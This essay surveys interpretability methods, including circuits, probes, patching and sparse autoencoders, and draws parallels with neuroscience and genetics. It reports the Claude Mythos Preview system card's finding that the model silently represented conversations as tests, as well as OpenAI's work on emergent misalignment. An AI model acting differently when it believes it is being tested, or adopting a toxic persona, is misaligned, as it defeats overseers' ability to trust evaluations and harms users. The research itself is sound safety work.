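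A decoder can find a signal in a region just because the signal is correlated with something else the region represents. The mice usually turned the wheel the correct way, so a decoder could identify the side of the image about 81% of the time from a region that represented only their choice. When Meshulam and colleagues compared trials that differed in the side of the image but matched in choice and other respects, fewer regions showed a visual signal. Geneticists have a similar problem because neighbouring variants are correlated. But a trait can't change the variants a person was born with, whereas a movement can change the activity of neurons all over the brain.

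Decoders can also combine signals that are very weak in individual neurons. Suppose a neuron's average activity before left and right turns differs by 0.2 standard deviations. A decoder using one such neuron predicts the turn correctly only 54% of the time. If 100 such neurons vary independently, the difference in their combined activity is √100 × 0.2 = 2 standard deviations, and the decoder is correct about 84% of the time. Together, the neurons carry information about the turn, but other parts of the brain may not combine their activity the way the decoder does.

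Some regions may receive a copy of a decision that other regions have already made. For example, the brain sends copies of movement commands to regions that predict the consequences of moving. Meshulam and colleagues analysed choice signals from before the wheel moved, so these can't be responses to the feel of the wheel, but they could be copies of the command to turn it. The researchers nevertheless conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of brain systems produces the behaviour. The recordings do rule out choice signals confined to a few regions, but a small group of regions could still be making the decision and sending copies to the others.

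Researchers have to interfere with regions to find out which ones matter. Meshulam and colleagues cite experiments in which silencing a region with a relevant signal hardly affected behaviour. The region may not have been involved, or other regions may have taken over its function. If silencing impairs the behaviour, the region might still provide something more general, like the transistors that seemed specific to *Donkey Kong*.

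Kim and colleagues' test was more informative because they could create a specific heading in the compass neurons and predict how the network would respond. In a comparable test in the mouse's medulla, researchers would change the neurons from their left-turn pattern to their right-turn pattern and check whether the mouse then turned the wheel to the right. The brain-wide map gives researchers a reason to try this in the medulla, but they still need a hypothesis about which neurons to change and how.

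## Looking for an expected mechanism inside a language model

Researchers can test a hypothesis about a mechanism much more directly in a language model than in a mouse's brain, because they can replace any of the model's activations and run it again on the same text. It is still hard to switch a mouse's neurons from one chosen pattern to another.

### A circuit for choosing a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues investigated how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John visited the park, John handed a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They chose this task partly because a simple algorithm solves it: find the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the remaining name.

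The model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and the difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 35. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task, reports an accuracy of only about 80%, perhaps because it counts an answer as right only if the name scores higher than every other word.

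GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. To find the heads that matter, Wang and colleagues used path patching, a more selective form of activation patching:

1. They ran the model on an ordinary sentence and on a version with three unrelated names.
2. They replaced one head's output with its output from the second version, but only on the direct route to the part of the model they were studying, which at first was the final logits.
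3. They measured how much the logit difference changed, and repeated this for every head.

Replacing any of three heads caused a large drop. These heads attended mostly to "Mary", and further tests showed that they copy whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues named them name movers. They then searched for the heads that influence where the name movers attend, then for the heads that influence those, and so on. They ended up with a circuit of 26 heads:

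| Heads | Apparent function |
|---|---|
| 9 duplicate token, induction and previous token heads | Detect that "John" has appeared before, and where |
| 4 S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| 3 name movers | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| 2 negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| 8 backup name movers | Mostly take over if the name movers are disabled |

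The simple algorithm did not predict the negative and backup heads. When the researchers disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, so they searched again and found that other heads had taken over. They had used theory to choose which behaviour to study and to predict roughly what they would find, but they identified the heads involved by testing every head.

### How well the circuit explains the behaviour

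To test the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it. This percentage measures faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour. But a smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads came closer, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a circuit includes everything that matters.

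The researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model to check whether both got worse by the same amount. The effects were similar when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. When they searched for the sets that made the two differ most, the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. They left the MLP layers running normally in these tests. The model could not do the task without the MLP layers after the first, and the circuit doesn't explain what those layers contribute.

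The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting duplicates, it should do worse when both names appear twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence in the middle that repeated the right name, such as one about Mary having a good day. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% for ordinary sentences. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

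*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) later showed that the 87% figure depends on seemingly minor choices. Wang and colleagues had described connections between heads but tested the circuit by replacing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced the individual connections outside the circuit, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

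The order of the arithmetic also matters. If C is the circuit's logit difference on a sentence and M is the full model's, researchers can calculate either of

$$\frac{\text{mean}(C)}{\text{mean}(M)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \text{mean}\left(\frac{C}{M}\right)$$

Suppose C is 3 and M is 4 for one sentence, and C is 0.6 and M is 0.1 for another. The first formula gives 88% and the second gives 338%. Wang and colleagues used the first. Miller and colleagues found scores for individual sentences far above and below the average, including a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many single sentences.

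This disagreement is partly about what the circuit should explain. Replacing a head's output with its average removes the information about which name is correct but keeps the information that a name should come next. Replacing it with zeros removes both, so a circuit that passes this test must also include the parts that cause the model to output a name. Miller and colleagues conclude that researchers have to specify the replacement method as part of the task.

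In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) devised three strict tests for a circuit. On a given input, the circuit should be as likely to outperform the full model as the full model is to outperform the circuit. With the circuit removed, the rest of the model should perform independently of the full model. The circuit should also contain no unnecessary connections. Two circuits that programmers had built into small models passed all three tests. The name circuit failed all three, and Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its connections with little effect. But the name circuit was still more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so Wang and colleagues had clearly not picked arbitrary heads.

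In the most informative test, *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) changed the sentences to create two kinds of prompt that the circuit should not be able to solve if it works as Wang and colleagues described. The circuit solved them anyway, much better than the full model did, and most of its heads behaved almost exactly as before. The heads help the model choose a name, but the description of how they help is incomplete.

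### What a successful probe shows

Researchers who expect a model to represent a particular concept often train a probe instead of tracing a circuit. A common kind calculates

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)}}$$

where x is the activation for a text and p is the estimated probability that the text involves the concept. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is close to 1 for texts with the concept and close to 0 for texts without it. Researchers then measure accuracy on new texts. This matters because a probe with 768 weights, one for each number in a layer of a small model, can usually fit any labels at all for a few hundred training texts, including random ones.

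Even high accuracy on new texts may reflect what the probe has learned instead of what the model has learned. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure this. Suppose a probe is meant to identify parts of speech. For the control task, researchers give every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always be a 3 and "run" always a 7, and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The model can't have learned them, so the probe has to memorize which word gets which label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as

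$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

If a probe gets 97% on parts of speech and 93% on arbitrary labels, its selectivity, the difference between the two, is only 4 points, and its success reveals little about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that flexible probes were hardly more accurate than simple ones on parts of speech, but much more accurate on arbitrary labels. They therefore recommended choosing probes with high selectivity.

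Even a selective probe can detect information that the model never uses, for example because a layer retains it from the representations of individual words. Researchers therefore still need patching to test whether the model uses the information.

### Findings in random networks

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis they used tested many small brain regions without correcting for the number of tests, so it found some whose activity seemed to respond to the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem.

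Researchers replaced the trained weights of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with random ones, which removed what it had learned about language. They gave the model 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations for each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted this better than chance on sentences it had not been trained on.

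A network with random weights still preserves information about its input. It turns the word "terrible" into roughly the same numbers each time, and a probe can learn that those numbers tend to occur in negative reviews. The probe correctly detects information about sentiment even though the network has learned nothing about it.

Méloux and colleagues cite earlier work on other methods. Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that heat maps meant to show which parts of an image matter to a network can look plausible even after the network's weights are randomized. Other researchers have obtained plausible features and circuits from random networks. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that methods for matching a network to a proposed algorithm can also succeed on random networks.

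As a remedy, Méloux and colleagues propose comparing the trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. Researchers apply the same method to B randomized networks and calculate

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

They tried this on three concepts, with 20 random versions of the model each time:

| Concept and model | Result for the trained model |
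|---|---|
| Sentiment in film reviews, BERT | Every layer beat guessing, but none differed significantly from random networks |
| Parts of speech, BERT | Only the middle layers did significantly better than random networks |
| Latitude and longitude of places, Pythia-160m | The final layers did significantly better than random networks |

For the third concept, they randomized the later layers but kept the trained representations of individual words, which already contained some geographical information.

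BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite this result. The probe's advantage over random networks tended to grow in later layers, and the test has limited power. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a result is non-significant at 0.05 if even one random network does as well as BERT. To correct for testing all 12 layers of BERT, researchers would need at least 239 random networks.

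Méloux and colleagues call this comparison "a very low bar" because a method can pass it and still give the wrong explanation. They think the deeper problem is that several explanations often fit the same measurements. If two parts of a network can each do a task alone, a circuit containing either one will pass a test of faithfulness. Testing more examples of the same kind can't show which circuit is right, just as studying more people can't show which of two genetic variants matters if the two always occur together.

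They therefore suggest that researchers state in advance which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. The best explanation, e, then minimizes the average error

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{true answer to } q,\ \text{answer from } e)\big]$$

where q is a question, such as what the model would output if a certain head were disabled, and D measures the error. If several explanations do equally well, researchers should report all of them as possible, or ask questions that separate them.

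### Patching the wrong direction

Changing activations can also mislead. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described an illusion that arises when researchers patch a single direction in an activation instead of the whole activation.

Suppose that direction u differs between two sentences but that no later part of the model reads it. Direction d has a strong effect on the output but is the same in both sentences. Both have length 1 and are at right angles. A researcher patches the direction between them, v = (u + d)/√2, by giving activation x the same component along v as activation s from the other sentence:

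$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big[\mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{x})\big]\,\mathbf{v}$$

If s and x differ by δ along u and are otherwise identical, this becomes

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \frac{\delta}{2}(\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{d})$$

The patch has changed the activation along d by δ/2, although the two sentences did not differ along d. The output changes, and the researcher concludes that the model stores the relevant information along v. But the output would not change if the researcher patched only u, only d, or the whole activation. A program that searches for the direction with the largest effect may well find v.

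Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small while studying the same name task. They also found a direction that did seem to carry the relevant information, where the earlier work on the circuit suggested it might be.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that some reasonable explanations would also count as illusions by this definition. They attributed the examples in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches. The algebra shows that the error is possible. The dispute is about how often it happens and whether splitting a direction into parts is a fair test for it.

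In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to find where language models store facts. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Eiffel Tower", until the model could no longer complete a fact about it. They then restored activations one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring middle MLP layers often had the largest effect, and changing the weights there let them replace one fact with another.

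In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether the first result explains the second. If it did, edits should work best in the layers where restoring the activations has the largest effect. They found almost no relationship between the size of that effect and the success of the edit. The choice of layer predicted success much better than where the fact seemed to be stored. In one variant of the editing task, the fact's apparent location improved the prediction slightly.

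Makelov and colleagues offered the explanation that an edit, like a misleading patch, can work through a direction the model doesn't normally use for the fact. In 2024, Phillip Guo and colleagues defended a different way of locating facts, which starts by working out which parts of a model look up a fact. They reported that edits to those parts held up better when they rephrased the question or tried to retrain the model on the old fact. Hase and colleagues' result therefore counts against one method of finding where to edit, but not necessarily against all of them.

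### Evaluation awareness

Safety testers want to know whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes that it is being tested. Probes are a natural way to look for this recognition because the concept is clear in advance and the model's text may not reveal it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes several attempts to measure it.

To make a probe, Anthropic wrote pairs of prompts that described the same situation, one of which said explicitly that it was a test. The probe was the difference between the average activations:

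$$\mathbf{v} = \text{mean}(\mathbf{x}\,|\,\text{test}) - \text{mean}(\mathbf{x}\,|\,\text{no test})$$

Anthropic compared the probe with an activation verbalizer, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. The verbalizer can invent details, and Anthropic called the probe "somewhat noisy". The probe's results correlated only weakly with judgments based on the verbalizer, but the two methods agreed on some transcripts. In one, a simulated credit union customer hinted at suicidal thoughts. The model responded as if the danger were real, but both methods indicated that it also represented the conversation as a test.

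The main figures come from the verbalizer and the model's text, not from the probe. In simulated conversations designed to test the model's behaviour, 7.6% of its responses showed awareness of being tested, usually without any mention of it in the text. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. As a control, Anthropic examined about 2,700 responses from its staff's ordinary coding work and found signs of awareness in seven. This suggests the method rarely gives false positives on coding work, but Anthropic notes that they might be more common in high-stakes conversations, which many of the tests simulate.

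Anthropic also tested whether such directions affect behaviour, using an earlier version of the model. It made three directions from pairs of prompts about tests, monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. Reducing the activations along these directions made the model mention testing less often and behave somewhat worse, mainly by cooperating more with users who wanted to misuse it. The effects on deception were small. Control directions made from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it, had smaller or non-significant effects.

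This experiment is better evidence than a probe's accuracy, because it shows that the directions influence what the model does and that an arbitrary disturbance is not enough to produce the effect. But it can't show that the directions represent only evaluation awareness. If prompts about tests also make the model more suspicious of the user, reducing the directions could make it less suspicious and therefore more willing to help with misuse. Anthropic could separate these explanations with pairs of prompts that differ in suspicion but not in whether they describe a test.

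### Failed replications and wrong explanations

Most candidate-gene findings about depression disappeared when researchers tested enough new people. Few language-model results would disappear when retested. GPT-2 small's weights are public and do not change, so Miller and colleagues and Shi and colleagues could test the same 26 heads. A probe will probably find sentiment in another BERT with random weights too, and a misleading patch can have the same effect on new sentences.

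These errors are more like the one about FTO, where researchers attributed a real association to the wrong gene. Testing more sentences won't correct a wrong explanation of a patch, just as studying more people would not have corrected the FTO mistake. Researchers need controls that would give a different result if the explanation were wrong, such as random networks or a separate test of each part of a direction.

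Some results are still due to chance, for example when a researcher tests many directions without correcting for the number of tests, as in the salmon study. Méloux and colleagues also cite studies in which probes and circuits failed on new kinds of input.

A mechanism found in one model may not exist in others, much as a genetic association found in one population may not hold in another. Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, a larger model from the same family. Again, only a few heads directly affected the choice of name, but some of them did not attend to either name, so they probably work differently from the name movers in the smaller model.

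## Cataloguing a language model's features without a target

Unlike the search for the name circuit, a search with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't have to start from a chosen behaviour. It is the closest equivalent interpretability has to a genome-wide scan. But geneticists know in advance which positions they will test, whereas an SAE has to learn the features it catalogues.

### What the loss rewards

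An SAE encodes an activation x as a list of latent activations z, then decodes z into a reconstruction x̂:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

Each column of the decoder matrix is one direction in the dictionary. In the simplest version, σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices and the constants b to minimize the loss given earlier, the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the latent activations.

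Suppose x has length a and points exactly along one dictionary direction of length 1. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is less than λ/2. The penalty therefore makes every active latent too weak and removes faint ones. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies two newer kinds of SAE that limit how many latents are active, regardless of their strength. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own threshold and adds λ to the loss for every latent that passes it.

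All these versions favour common features. If a feature has strength a and occurs in a share f of tokens, a latent for it reduces the average squared error by at most about fa², so a feature that matters only in rare situations may never get a latent. A genome-wide scan similarly ranks variants by how much variation they explain across the population.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) demonstrated this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, ranging from very rare to common. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered almost all of them, while one of the other types recovered three features.

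Limiting the number of active latents can also distort the latents an SAE learns, through what researchers call feature absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a latent for words that start with L and another for "lion". An SAE can reconstruct the activation for "lion" with both latents, but it needs only one active latent if that latent combines the two directions. The general latent then stays inactive on "lion", which makes its label misleading.

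Anthropic's interpretability team popularized SAEs in October 2023, when it decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a tiny language model into about 4,000 latents. In May 2024, it trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the team increased that latent's activation to make a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in all its answers.

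### Dark matter

Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately, but researchers at OpenAI found in 2024 that the reconstruction error seems to level off above zero. Engels and colleagues call the unexplained part dark matter. As with missing heritability, it could consist of many units that a larger search would find, or of something that this kind of search cannot find.

To distinguish these possibilities, they tried to predict the error from the original activation. They looked for a matrix B such that

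$$\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \approx B\mathbf{x}$$

and tested it on activations they had not used to fit it. Depending on the SAE, the matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error. If an SAE leaves out a feature that lies along some direction, a matrix can recover it from x, so the predictable part may contain features that a larger dictionary would learn.

The unpredictable part, by contrast, stayed about the same size as the dictionary grew in the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, as long as the number of active latents stayed the same. SAEs that Engels and colleagues trained on this part alone rebuilt it worse and had less interpretable latents. The model still seems to use this part, because leaving it out made the model's predictions worse roughly in proportion to the part's size.

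Larger genetic studies of height eventually located nearly all of the heritability that common variants explain. If the trend that Engels and colleagues found continues, larger sparse autoencoders of the same kind will not capture activations as completely. Engels and colleagues also found that large sparse autoencoders tend to fail on the same tokens as small ones.

### Different dictionaries from the same model

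An SAE starts training from random numbers, which a seed determines. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with about 33,000 latents, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. To compare the dictionaries, they paired up the latents so as to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. (A similarity of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles.)

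Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs of the small model, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who trains one SAE will therefore miss interpretable latents that another seed would have produced.

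Longer training made the dictionaries more similar, but larger dictionaries overlapped less. SAEs trained with the older penalty on total activation were more stable than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of small dictionaries trained with that penalty had found more than 90% overlap.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent in one dictionary reappeared in the others. Latents reappeared about 75% of the time on average, though only their decoder directions had to match. Most latents reappeared in nearly all of the dictionaries or in almost none.

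The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their labels more often described fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. They also had much less effect on the reconstruction and the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable latents for every stable one to make up for the difference in frequency.

Together, however, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every dictionary, so they were not just noise. In three dimensions, for example, two sets of perpendicular axes can be chosen so that no axis in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any axis in the other. Both sets describe the whole space, but by the 0.7 rule they share no axes. If a model uses the whole region rather than particular directions within it, there may be no right set of latents for an SAE to find.

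Researchers can at least identify stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several SAEs and initialized a new dictionary with the most reproducible ones. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that statistics from a single run can distinguish stable latents from unstable ones fairly well. However, when 256 latents were active at once instead of 64 or 128, hardly any were stable at any training length tested.

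*Aligned Training* (2026) reports more similar dictionaries after a change to the training method. It also warns that an earlier method appeared to stabilize dictionaries only because the SAEs had started from the same random numbers. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that all share one seed. Agreement between SAEs that start from the same random numbers is weak evidence that a result replicates.

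Geneticists don't have this problem, because the variants they test exist before anyone runs a scan. Two scans may find different associations, but geneticists can compare the results for the same variant.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

A latent that reappears under every seed may still reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned, as the sentiment probe did in a randomized BERT. Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran the same check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained SAEs on ordinary Pythia models and on versions with random weights, then had a language model label 100 latents from each SAE. They scored each label by how well the language model could use it to judge which marked tokens really activated the latent.

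The scores were often similar for trained and random networks, especially in larger models. In a control, a trained model received random numbers in place of each word's usual representation, and its scores were close to chance. The labels therefore accurately described when latents were active, but this accuracy did not show that the network had learned anything.

The trained and random networks did differ in the range of tokens their latents responded to. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract features. In the random networks, most latents responded to only one token or a few, even in later layers. Heap and colleagues accept that some latents from trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but they object to using average scores as evidence of it.

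Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model but restricted the SAE. In one version, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder, and in a third, the directions could move only until their similarity to their starting values fell to 0.8. These restricted SAEs scored nearly as well as ordinary ones:

| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
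| Accuracy of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Share of variation explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The SAEs whose directions could move a limited amount from their random starting points could still learn a lot. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to that point. That is very high in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, where random directions are almost always nearly at right angles. The fully fixed versions are a cleaner test, and they also remained competitive. The results show that high scores on these measures are weak evidence for a dictionary, but they do not show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing.

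### Dictionaries against probes

If SAE latents correspond to the concepts a model uses, a classifier built from a few of them might ignore accidental patterns in its training data and work better on new kinds of text. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 on the detection of harmful requests. Some requests included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to trick a model into complying. The researchers tested the classifiers on different datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

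An ordinary probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on the new data. A classifier that used the single best latent couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new data. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on the new data, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

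The team decided to give research on SAEs a lower priority, partly because other groups had reported similar failures. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE classifiers on 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognizing basketball players' names and front-page headlines. They imagined a practitioner who chooses whichever of five ordinary methods does best on validation data. They then added SAE classifiers to the options and checked whether the chosen method did better on separate test data. This avoids crediting SAEs for results that look good only because researchers picked them afterwards.

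On average, adding SAEs did not help, even with little training data or very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples. SAE classifiers did no better than an ordinary probe when many training labels were wrong, and often did worse on altered texts. One latent, for instance, detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but was not active on the French translation.

Some of the SAEs' apparent successes depended on weak baselines. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE classifiers use every token in a text, they beat probes that used only the last token on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. When the probes could also use every token, the figure fell to 8.7%. One latent seemed to reveal many wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset, but an ordinary probe revealed them too. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers write that promising results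 for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to DeepMind's conclusions. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not make classifiers work better on new data, so the experiments mainly tested whether classifiers do better when they rely on a few understandable concepts. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that he would have accepted a small disadvantage, but that such a large gap suggested the SAEs had not found the right concept. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that the model's own concept might differ slightly from the dataset's, in which case a probe would learn the dataset's concept while an SAE might correctly find the model's. Predicting whether the model will refuse a request would be a fairer test.

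Peng and colleagues, who recommend SAEs for finding unknown concepts, are not surprised that SAEs lost to probes in these comparisons. A probe can use all the information in the activation, while an SAE's reconstruction adds none and usually loses some. But an SAE can supply a list of concepts to consider, which a probe cannot do. In one study they cite, an SAE produced concepts that predict the party of a speaker in Congress.

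Nanda agrees that most of the promising applications are of this kind. The DeepMind team used SAEs to discover that its harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. But SAEs need to be compared with strong alternatives when they are used for discovery, too. Marks mentions an exercise in which teams had to work out what was wrong with a model, and simply searching its training data turned out to be a good alternative to SAEs. Peng and colleagues' distinction explains why SAEs did worse than probes, but it does not establish that SAEs are the best tool for finding unknown concepts.

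### A screen for emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a small dataset) to write insecure code also made it malicious in unrelated conversations. They called this emergent misalignment. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced it with several kinds of bad advice (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

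Nothing in the training data described a general wish to do harm, so it was not obvious which concept to look for. The OpenAI team therefore searched a dictionary of 2.1 million latents, which it had trained on GPT-4o's activations:

1. They gave 44 prompts to the original model and to nine misaligned versions. For each latent, they calculated the average increase in activation after fine-tuning.
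2. They selected 1,000 latents with large increases.
3. They steered the original model with each of these. If d is the latent's direction and c sets the strength, steering replaces every activation x in that layer with x + cd.
4. They tested the most effective latents again, at strengths that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and kept the 10 that caused the most misalignment.
5. They examined texts that strongly activate these 10 to work out what each latent represents.

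The strongest of the 10 latents responds to speech by morally questionable characters, and the team named it "toxic persona". Steering with it made the original model answer like a comically evil character. Most of the others respond to sarcasm or fiction. The team suggests that the model learned to imitate such characters during its original training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens these personas because they make bad advice more likely.

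The toxic persona latent had only the tenth-largest increase in activation, and none of the nine latents above it was among the final 10. The researchers needed the steering experiments to find the causes because, as in genome-wide scans, the highest-ranked candidates were not reliably the ones that mattered.

Testing 1,000 latents and keeping the best 10 tends to overestimate their effects. But Wang and colleagues also reduced misalignment by steering misaligned models in the opposite direction, which would be unlikely if the 10 had stood out only by chance. The toxic persona latent also separated the misaligned models they examined from the well-behaved ones. In models trained on mixtures of good and bad data, this latent became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while misalignment appeared only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

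Later researchers have used stricter controls. Fine-tuning on car advice may activate latents for cars, whether the advice is good or bad. Averaging over nine models reduces this problem, and *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) addresses it by comparing each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same subject. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the persona directions before anyone has made the model misaligned, and compares their effects with those of random directions. Finding the directions beforehand is better evidence that the persona already existed than finding them afterward.

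The SAE was helpful but perhaps not essential. In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues also found a direction that controls emergent misalignment, by subtracting the average activation for good answers from the average for bad ones. The SAE also divided the change into parts that the researchers could name, such as toxic speech and sarcasm. Wang and colleagues report making faster progress with it than with simpler methods.

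The researchers also acknowledge that they chose an easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, had prompts that produced it and could grade it automatically, and the brief fine-tuning had changed little else. Their screen didn't target particular latents, but it did start with a known behaviour, much as a genome-wide scan starts with a trait. When they ranked latents on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. But without a known behaviour to measure, they could not have run the steering step and would have had to recognize these latents from their labels.

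### Connections between features

A list of features does not explain how a model uses them. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this with attribution graphs. They replaced the MLP layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku with transcoders, the SAE relatives that Deng and Jin used on Gemma. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and removed the weakest connections.

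The researchers asked the model to continue a poem whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written the first word of the next line, although the researchers had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit", and when they inserted a feature for "green", it ended in "green". The model had therefore chosen a rhyme in advance and written towards it.

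The researchers formed the hypothesis that the model was planning only after looking at the dictionary's features, and they confirmed it with interventions. Someone who already suspected planning could also detect it with a probe for the planned word. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their published examples are not typical.

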